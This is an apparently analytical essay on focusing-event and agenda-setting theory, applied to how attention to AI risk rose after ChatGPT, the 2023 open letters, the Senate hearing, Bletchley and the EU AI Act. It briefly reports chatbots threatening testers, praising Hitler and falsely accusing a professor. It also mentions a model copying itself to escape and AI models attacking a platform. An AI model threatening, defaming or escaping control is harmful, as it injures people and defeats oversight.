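# Focusing events and attention to AI risk in public policy

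## How events put problems on the government's agenda

In public-policy research, a focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Earthquakes, oil spills and plane crashes are the usual examples. Political scientists have used the idea since the 1980s to help explain why governments take up some problems and not others that may be just as serious.

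Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two rather different sets of worries, present harms and catastrophic risk. Present harms are injuries AI already causes to identifiable people, such as deepfake abuse, biased decisions or harm to children who use chatbots. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass casualties, vast damage or loss of human control, including human extinction. When a product fails in front of the ordinary people who use it (a consumer-facing failure), the news is mostly about present harms. Dealing with the failure might lead officials to ask about catastrophic risk as well, or it might leave them less time for that risk. Research on how issues reach government agendas, nearly all of it about hazards other than AI, gives reasons to expect either outcome.

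### Why attention runs short

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes an American government in which agencies, lobbyists, academics and reporters give policymakers more information than they can easily sift, some of it solid and some heavily slanted. Officials can attend to only part of it. Agenda setting is the process that determines which information they act on and which problems get their attention. The resulting agenda is the short list of problems to which officials are giving serious attention at a given time.

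A government can deal with thousands of subjects at once and still have a short agenda, because of how it divides the work. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) use the organisational theorist Herbert Simon's distinction between parallel and serial processing. Communities of specialists handle most issues in parallel, so the people who allocate radio frequencies do not slow down the people who run crop insurance. Congress as a whole and the president work serially, on one or a few high-profile matters at a time. Specialists can make small adjustments on their own, but big changes usually need the attention of Congress or the president, and many other issues are waiting for it too.

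### Three streams and a window

The best-known account of how problems reach the government's agenda is John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people in US health and transport policy. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon rejected the textbook order in which a policymaker spots a problem, civil servants draw up options and the policymaker picks the best. He instead described three streams, each moving at its own pace.

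The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention, which officials learn about from statistics, complaints about existing programmes and events. The policy stream holds proposals, which researchers, congressional staff, agency analysts and interest groups circulate and amend, often for years. Kingdon called this process "softening". A proposal survives if it looks technically workable, fits the specialists' values, costs a tolerable amount and stands some chance with the public and elected politicians. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised groups and turnover of people in office, which together give policymakers a motive and an opportunity to act.

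A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has a real chance of adoption because problem, solution and politics line up. A disaster or an election can open one. The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, follows Kingdon in listing why windows close: the problem seems fixed, people conclude that nothing will happen, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or people fail to settle on a single alternative. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close before anyone uses them.

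The solution has to exist beforehand because attention can shift to a new problem within days, while a workable plan for major change takes far longer. Attention will often have moved on before anyone can develop one from scratch. This makes policy entrepreneurs important. These are people or groups who use their time, money or reputation to attach a favoured solution to a problem. They do most of their work in years when attention is low, circulating papers, testifying, drafting bills and waiting for a problem that fits.

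After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, long before the attacks had been fully investigated. The commission that investigated them did not begin until more than a year later, and reported in 2004. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, points out that the political right had wanted many of the act's provisions, perhaps most, for years.

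Cairney and Zahariadis, drawing on Kingdon, note that a problem may hold officials' attention only when they know a solution exists. An event is seldom enough by itself, and on a crowded agenda even a major one may fade unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds", in Kingdon's phrase. Events also have a cumulative effect. Every mention of aviation accidents in Kingdon's transport interviews came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego late the previous year and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago that year.

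### What makes an event a candidate

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, cut the term down in 1997 to something a researcher could count. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper of which Birkland is a co-author, restate the definition. A potential focusing event meets these conditions:

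- It is sudden. Groups that like current policy get little time to prepare their account of what happened.
- It is relatively rare. Birkland suspects that events which become frequent may stop focusing anyone's attention.
- It does harm, or reveals "the possibility of future harms". An accident that hurts nobody can therefore qualify, if it shows that something worse could follow.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", meaning people who share a stake without sharing an address. Concentration matters a good deal here. A plane crash kills many people in one place, whereas road accidents kill more people in total, but separately.
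- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously", so that officials cannot deal with it quietly first.

For AI, the last condition will often be the difficult one to meet, because a company can know about a failure of its own system well before anyone else does.

In this definition, "potential" means that an event has the right features but its effect on the agenda is not yet known. Birkland looks for effects over roughly the two years after the event, and many events that meet every condition have few effects.

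### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and reactors

Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared four kinds of event and found that they led to different kinds of politics. The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes is the most instructive because both are deadly, destructive natural disasters. According to lecture slides on the study at MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland's model of agenda change fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. The model uses media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, the number of participants in the discussion and its tone. There is also more politics around earthquakes. Witnesses before Congress who discussed earthquakes without naming a particular one talked mainly about the national programme to reduce earthquake damage, while witnesses on hurricanes talked about disaster relief whether or not they named a storm.

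The difference comes from the experts already working on each hazard. Birkland called natural-disaster policy a "policy without publics" because few ordinary citizens organise around it between disasters, so progress depends on technical experts. Earthquakes had a long-established community of such experts in California who wanted mitigation, meaning measures taken beforehand to lessen the damage. Hurricanes had much less of an expert community, and the damage they caused brought relief money but, for the most part, no discussion of prevention.

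Oil spills draw a response from an organised public. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and pictures of oiled birds and sea mammals spread across the country. Congress had been deadlocked on oil-spill legislation for fourteen years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Birkland tracked who testified before committees and found that environmental groups appeared more often after the spill and named particular spills. Oil companies appeared less often, and they discussed oil spills as a general problem while avoiding the *Exxon Valdez*.

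In 1979, ten years before the spill, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. By all accounts the accident killed no one, and it left no damage that cameras could show. The nuclear industry, by contrast, readily sent witnesses to Congress, who described the accident as a success because the back-up systems had worked. Opponents of nuclear power were also well organised, and the two sides were already hostile to each other. The accident led to less concrete change than the spill.

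Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, draws on a 1998 article by Birkland to argue that an event does not automatically open a window for policy change. Whether it does depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. A summary of Birkland's argument at MIT OpenCourseWare gives three reasons why events shift power toward groups that want change: more attention brings more criticism of current policy, suddenness leaves the groups in power less time to present the event favourably, and advocates gain members and protesters. These effects require people to criticise and recruit, which helps explain why organised groups matter. Still, four kinds of disaster make a small sample, and the oil and nuclear cases differ in visible damage as well as in organisation. Three Mile Island suggests that readiness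 can also help opponents of change, since the industry was ready as well.

### What happens after the alarm

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle, in which public interest in a problem usually rises with alarm and fades as the costs of solving it become clear. The cycle has five stages: a pre-problem stage, in which the condition exists but few people care; alarmed discovery, along with enthusiasm for solving the problem quickly; a realisation of what a solution would cost; a gradual decline of interest; and a post-problem stage, in which interest occasionally revives. Simonpoli (2023) attributes the decline to some people losing heart, others seeing that change would threaten their own position, and others getting bored, often because a newer issue has just reached the alarm stage.

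Downs based his account of the issue-attention cycle on impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in the 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity then fell, but stayed above its earlier level. In the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s and showed the pattern most clearly, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Agencies are a crude proxy for attention, and decades are a coarse unit, but the result makes sense because an agency founded during the alarm keeps its staff, budget and clients after public attention moves on.

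Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium places such surges in a longer history. It holds that policy in most areas barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. During the quiet periods, a settled group of insiders often holds what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. The group controls the institutions that make decisions, and a widely accepted image of the subject protects that control. People once associated civilian nuclear power with progress and expertise. When opponents linked it to danger and pollution, outsiders felt entitled to a say, and the monopoly began to weaken.

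Changes of this kind can reinforce themselves. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings about crime all increased together, and Baumgartner and colleagues decline to name any one of them as the main cause. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three trends then diverged again. The theory also emphasizes the venue, the institution that takes up a problem, such as a committee, agency, court or state legislature. Campaigners who fail in Congress can try a state, and vice versa.

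Such a burst can start with an event, but it can also start when pressure builds up through small changes. Crises that arrive slowly are therefore hard to fit into the classic theory. Many commentators in 2020 called COVID-19 a focusing event, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it failed most of Birkland's conditions. It was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, since Chinese officials reported the cluster in December 2019 and the United States did not find its first case until January 20, 2020. It also struck the whole world rather than a definable place, and American health officials knew of it at least a week before the general public did.

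Yet it dominated the agenda as few sudden events have. DeLeo and colleagues compared outbreaks from 1995 to 2020 by counting mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times*. They report that each additional 1.7 million or so cases came with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the *Times*. They appear to read the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages, in which case the true effects are larger. They conclude that slow indicators and sudden events lie on a continuum. Cases that accumulate fast enough start to look like a single event, and a long crisis can open several policy windows in a row. This is relevant to AI harms that come to light one lawsuit or one victim at a time.

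People may also be getting harder to alarm. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) used Google searches to measure public interest over a year in 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Interest was significantly lower for the storms during and after the pandemic. The proposed cause is numbing, in which large volumes of information, misinformation and partisan dispute make events, and the stories people tell about them, less able to hold attention. Six storms per period is a small sample, and the comparison alone cannot rule out other causes, such as differences between the storms or changes in how people look for news. If the effect is real, though, AI incidents since 2023 have met a less attentive public than they would have in 2015.

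### A hearing is not a law

Drawing attention to a problem is separate from getting a policy adopted. Signé reviews work that divides Kingdon's policy window into an agenda window, in which a problem and a proposal are joined, and a decision window, in which politicians try to get the proposal adopted. Vetoes and party numbers can block adoption at this second stage. Baumgartner and colleagues hold that a problem must reach the agenda before major change can happen, but that reaching it does not guarantee change.

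School shootings are the standard American example. After two students murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, politicians and reporters blamed guns, video games, music, parents and inadequate school funding. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security. Birkland argues that it did so because it could legislate on those things. In his account, the First Amendment protects entertainment, local authorities run the schools, and the gun lobby blocked gun control. Groups that oppose change can call for calm, warn against haste and wait for Downs's third stage, without having to win the argument in the first month.

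Laws passed after a disaster may do little to prevent the next one. Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for relief, testing and care but did not change institutions to prevent another pandemic. Disasters can also hinder policies that would address their causes. In *Defocusing Disasters*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) model climate disasters that make people value emissions cuts more but also destroy output and force governments to pay for rebuilding. Concern can therefore rise without policy becoming stronger. The model is theoretical, but it includes a cost that the older literature mostly left out.

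### Displacement and spillover

When two problems are related, such as present harms from AI and catastrophic risk from AI, an event about one may also change attention to the other. Displacement occurs when rising attention to one kind of AI risk reduces attention to another, and spillover occurs when it increases attention to the other.

The argument for displacement is that Congress and the presidency work through issues serially. If they can handle only a few at a time, a new issue pushes another out. DeLeo and colleagues describe how COVID-19 bills dominated the work of Congress in the spring of 2020 and much other business slipped to later in the year. Competition for attention may not explain the whole delay, because the virus also kept members away from Washington. Displacement can also be deliberate. DeLeo and colleagues note that on bitterly contested issues, policy entrepreneurs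 may fill the debate with their own version of a problem to leave no room for rivals.

The argument for spillover is that an event can draw attention to related problems beyond those it exposed. The hijackers of September 11 got small weapons through airport checkpoints and broke into unlocked cockpits. Congress discussed screening and cockpit doors afterward, but Birkland found that the attacks also revived a wide range of other ideas about aviation security, from bomb detection to checks on airport staff. Specialists had held most of these ideas for years, and the attacks led Congress to consider them.

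Whether an event spreads attention this way depends in part on whether people see the two problems as one subject. Hurricanes and climate change are a useful comparison because a storm is immediate and visible, while climate change is gradual and, to many people, abstract. A study of 65 million tweets about 18 hurricanes between 2010 and 2021, reported by Scientific American, found that posts about climate change jumped whenever a storm hit. Such spillover of attention need not change opinions. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the south-eastern United States in 2024, but it changed neither people's views on climate change nor their intentions to vote for politicians who want stricter climate policy, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026).

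Whether a researcher finds spillover or displacement can depend on how they measure attention. In an invented example, newspapers run 100 stories about AI in the month before an event, 20 of them about catastrophe, and 180 in the month after, 30 of them about catastrophe. The number of catastrophe stories rises by half, but their share falls from 20% to about 17% because other AI stories grow faster, from 80 to 150. A researcher who counts stories would report spillover, while one who calculates shares of the same coverage would report displacement.

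Neither the count nor the share is enough, because both definitions depend on what the event caused. If coverage of catastrophe rose from 20 stories to 30 but would have reached 40 without the event, the event reduced it by ten. If coverage would have stayed at 20, the event added ten. The effect of a smaller share also depends on the venue. A newspaper or website can publish more AI stories when interest grows, so a smaller share may still mean more readers for warnings of catastrophe. A committee has a limited number of hearing days, so a smaller share soon means fewer hours. Studies that have applied these theories to AI by counting documents, hearings and news stories have to choose between the same measures.

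### Events that become "focusing" afterwards

The main weakness of this research is that people often call an event "focusing" only after policy has changed. Birkland admits that his own theory is "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains past events rather than predicting future ones. He also says that scholars tend to study fields where disasters are common, and so may be choosing their cases by the outcome. A researcher who starts from a new law and looks back for a cause will nearly always find one, because something bad has nearly always happened recently. For example, Baumgartner and Jones found that civilian nuclear power was already "for all practical purposes, dead" as an option by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which regularly appears on lists of events that led to policy change.

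Researchers use the vocabulary of Kingdon's framework loosely. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply the framework, and they repeat an earlier complaint that its users don't define its terms the same way. Cairney (2017) considers most applications superficial.

Working backwards from peaks in public attention can identify the kinds of event that come before them. Crellin and MacNeil (2026), in *“Focusing Events” and Public Attention to Climate Change in Australia*, take the highest peaks in Australian searches about climate change between 2004 and 2022 and look for what led to each. This method cannot give the odds that a given event will produce a peak, because it leaves out the events that produced none.

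A better design selects events first and then looks at what followed. UC Davis's *What Is a Media Storm?* describes how Amber Boydstun and colleagues paired similar events, only one of which set off a media storm, a surge of coverage lasting at least a week. A storm needed a dramatic event, a political setting that made the story resonate, and free space on the news agenda. A similar study of AI would choose incidents by their features on the day they became public, and would include incidents after which nothing changed.

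## ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023

The AI company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Murray (2023) reports that it had more than 100 million users by January 2023. By that spring, legislators in Washington and Brussels were arguing about how to respond. The launch only partly fits the definition of a focusing event when judged by its features on the day rather than by what came after it.

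### A launch without a disaster

The launch was sudden for nearly everyone outside OpenAI, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time. It was also a fairly rare kind of event. OpenAI had already shown the public an image generator, DALL·E, but that caused much less discussion.

The condition about harm is harder to meet because the launch itself injured nobody. Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal the possibility of future harm. ChatGPT qualifies on that reading, but so would almost any powerful new product. The harm also did not fall on a definable community, though teachers came closest to being one. PBS described how the worry started as a panic among educators about cheating on homework, then spread to false information, copyright and jobs.

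ChatGPT's release was also sudden in a different way from the disasters Birkland studied. OpenAI chose the date and wrote the announcement, so the company that new rules would apply to was the first to describe the event.

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez et al., 2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, using a broader sense of the term that includes staged occasions. The study covers 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the nine weeks after the launch. People with programming and mathematical skills tended to join the discussion early and to be positive, while people who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, and much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Twitter users were not representative of the public, but the pattern resembles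 Birkland's account of how disasters bring new participants into a debate.

The launch also affected Congress. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a hearing in May 2023 that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not yet reached public consciousness (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Like COVID-19, ChatGPT reached the agenda without meeting all of Birkland's conditions.

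### The call for a six-month pause

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. On March 28, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and dated March 22. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

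The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They raised both present and future worries, asking whether machines should be allowed to flood the public with propaganda and automate fulfilling jobs, and whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization".

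According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on March 29, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Someone had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added false names. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures.

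The institute acted as a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense. It had worked on AI policy for years, had supported the European Union's AI Act, and published a paper of detailed recommendations on April 12. It was open about its purpose, writing that the letter could "help channel the political will" toward the measures it recommended. It said this was already happening, because UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to urge governments to move faster on AI ethics.

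### The distraction objection

The best-known objection came three days later from four researchers. The letter's first reference was their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

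They argued mainly that talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention to hypothetical risks and away from what companies are already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without permission, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They attributed this focus to longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology.

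They also argued that describing software as a mind suggests that the software is the agent, when people built it and put it to use. Accountability, they wrote, belongs with the builders. They objected to who was setting the priorities and wanted a say for migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, and artists whose work companies had taken. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, made the point more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

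Gebru and her co-authors went too far when they wrote in their statement that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter discussed propaganda and jobs and included a call for liability, though it left out the treatment of data workers and the taking of data.

The Future of Life Institute replied the same day that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and listed policies against them that it had backed. "These are not mutually exclusive challenges," it wrote. That is a fair answer to the charge of not caring, but it doesn't address the claim about attention, because an organisation can care about two problems while the press and Congress have time for only one. Gebru and colleagues, however, had no measurements to show that coverage of present harms had fallen, or had grown less than it otherwise would have. Researchers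 have since tested the claim with experiments.

The objection had appeared in print before the letter, in an opinion piece that the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* ran on February 24, 2023, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Six days earlier, the newspaper had run one accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Both are among 74 opinion pieces about AI, published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023, that Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read and classified for *Setting the AI Agenda*.

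The collection gives an early indication that neither worry crowded out the other in Sweden in the first year after ChatGPT. The number of pieces about AI rose sharply from January 2023. Those about concrete, short-term risks increased most, while those about hypothetical or existential risks increased more modestly. Over the whole period, 31 pieces were mainly about short-term risk, 11 about long-term risk and 32 about neither. Politicians wrote none of the pieces on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four. The numbers are small and come from one country. One of the researchers had also co-written two of the pieces, including the one about scaremongering, although colleagues classified those.

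### The Senate hearing of May 16

Seven weeks after the pause letter, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of a planned series of hearings on rules for AI. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a short speech written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter.

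The senators talked mostly about present harms and ones they expected soon. Blumenthal called job losses his "biggest nightmare". Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota worried about elections. Her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and it had sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to know who would pay songwriters when software imitated Garth Brooks. Other senators raised bias, children's safety, predictive policing, and the power of a few large companies. Marcus described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, and another that seemed to have played a role in a suicide. He had turned from technical writing to policy that February, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved.

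Senators repeatedly compared AI with social media. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to seize that moment" with social media and now had a second chance, and many of his colleagues said much the same. The comparison raised harms such as invasion of privacy, bullying of children and false news, but not human extinction.

Little of the nearly three-hour hearing dealt with catastrophe, and nobody used the word "extinction" in the spoken testimony. Blumenthal came close when he quoted Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he then suggested that Altman may have meant the threat to jobs. Altman, in his answer, talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not really Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that the industry could cause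 "significant harm to the world", without explaining how.

John Kennedy of Louisiana more bluntly asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. He later suggested that any model able to help create new biological agents should need a licence. Near the end, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", adding that he didn't think AI had reached that point. Altman agreed that the discussion had mostly been about current risks and called this appropriate, but asked for time on more capable systems too.

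Altman wanted an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the scheme was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and not for what models could do then. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, one of the keenest supporters of licensing, had come to it from a different problem. He had described a mother who could not sue a social media company after bullying drove her child to suicide. His support is an example of the joining of problem and solution that Kingdon described, because he was thinking about an injury that had already happened when he backed a remedy meant for more dangerous future systems.

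The pause itself had little support. When Hawley asked about it, Marcus said the focus should be on a moratorium on deployment until there were good safety cases for new systems. Altman objected to a pause of fixed length and preferred safety tests, though he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Blumenthal warned that adversaries would not stop. Cory Booker of New Jersey said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed that a pause was not realistic, and said he had signed the letter to call attention to how serious the problems were. Even so, seven weeks after publication, the letter had led senators to question three witnesses about its main demand.

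Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in June 2023 to help people AI had already harmed. It would have denied generative AI the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In September they published a framework that included licensing for advanced general-purpose models, partly to guard against future dangers. Congress enacted neither the bill nor the licensing proposal.

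### One sentence on extinction

On May 30, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for a specific law, agency or pause.

That made it easier for company leaders to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. Far fewer people signed it than the pause letter, but they included people who were building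 the systems in question.

The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise, writing in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, answered the distraction objection in advance by saying that governments should confront threats to human existence while dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation. His press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, which suggests that the public was already uneasy.

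### Washington and Bletchley

Altman and other chief executives had met White House officials in early May, before the extinction statement, and seven companies made voluntary safety commitments in July. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered both kinds of risk. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. The provisional reporting threshold for most models was 10²⁶ computing operations. The order also dealt with discrimination, workers, privacy, fraud and the labelling of synthetic content.

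Two days later the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Catastrophic risk from AI was more prominent on the agenda than at any earlier meeting of governments.

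The extinction statement may have helped bring about the summit, which Britain announced on June 7, eight days after the statement appeared. But Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, and the joint statement after that meeting had already mentioned existential threats. The same company leaders were briefing governments in private and signing public warnings, so it is hard to separate the effect of the signatures from that of the meetings.

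Bletchley was also the best example for the distraction objection. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had left out the people AI affected most. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, argued in a London speech on the opening day that when a faulty algorithm cuts off an old man's health care, that is existential for him. The criticism shows how narrow the summit's focus was. But the summit was one venue, and a large share of Biden's order, issued the same week, dealt with present harms.

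President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded around the time of the Bletchley summit outlasted it under new names. This fits Peters and Hogwood's account, in which organisations set up during an alarm tend to survive it.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. Its draft sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for tools that choose job applicants and almost none for spam filters. At the May hearing Montgomery praised this approach, and Hirono identified its weakness. She said the same tool could produce a joke or something like election fraud. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it is hard to decide which rules apply to it under a law organised by use.

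European legislators were working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. The member states agreed their version of the AI Act on December 6, 2022, six days after the launch, and it included a section on general-purpose AI that they had negotiated over the previous year. ChatGPT made the problem urgent and showed the public what such a model was. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version with specific duties for the makers of foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation instead in November, but the negotiators settled on binding rules in December.

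The final act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers, with some exemptions for open-source models, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main American threshold. Its preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons and problems of human control among the possible risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

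An event that was not a catastrophe therefore led Europe to adopt binding rules partly aimed at catastrophic risk. Europe already had a bill in progress and a draft section to expand. Congress had neither, and in May 2023 PBS reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules like Europe's.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, this time without an event like ChatGPT's release to prompt it. It was as short as the extinction statement but asked for much more. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

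More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed the call for a superintelligence ban by launch day, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*. They included Hinton, Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Biden. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the institute later listed 134,015 signatories. The pause letter had taken seven weeks to reach about 27,000 signatures, according to the figure Marcus gave the Senate.

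The statement also received wide coverage, including from the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) went online at 12:01 a.m. Washington time, which suggests that reporters had received the statement under embargo. A letter's organisers can thus imitate one feature of a focusing event by arranging for everyone to learn of the letter at once.

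The policy response was much smaller, and no major government adopted the ban. In the same newsletter, the institute welcomed two new California laws, one on the safety practices of large AI developers and one on companion chatbots, but Governor Gavin Newsom had signed both before the statement came out.

The 2025 statement drew more signatures than the pause letter and made the news around the world, even though no event had already created attention for it to build on. This suggests that open letters can attract attention without such an event. However, signing a web page takes little effort, and the institute had a newsletter with more than 60,000 subscribers and a list of celebrities to help, so signatures are better evidence of an organiser's reach than of a change in what officials are working on.

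The 2023 letters reached officials who were already looking for something to do about AI, and seem to have affected what those officials discussed more than how much they discussed AI. Hawley's hearing would probably have taken place without the pause letter, since he attributed it to the technology's sudden fame, but he would have had no six-month moratorium to ask about. The extinction statement gave politicians respectable names to cite when they raised a subject that had sounded eccentric a year earlier.

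The comparison can't show how much the missing event mattered, because a ban on superintelligence is a more drastic request than a six-month pause or a call to make AI risk a priority, and by 2025 the White House had turned against the kind of regulation Biden had begun. AI company employees published another letter in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That case comes closer to showing what happens when a warning and a harmful event coincide.

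## Chatbots that misbehaved in public: Bing, Gemini and Grok

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing on February 7, 2023, ten weeks after the launch of ChatGPT and seven weeks before the pause letter. Within days it threatened some of the people testing it. A year later, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers, and in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. Millions of people saw or read about these failures, but very few were injured by them.

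All three incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's launch did, because each was a sudden, public failure that suggested worse harm could follow. Commentators took Bing as a sign of unpredictable machines, Gemini as a sign of political bias and Grok mainly as a sign of a careless owner, although the companies' technical explanations differed much less.

### Bing's threats and declarations of love

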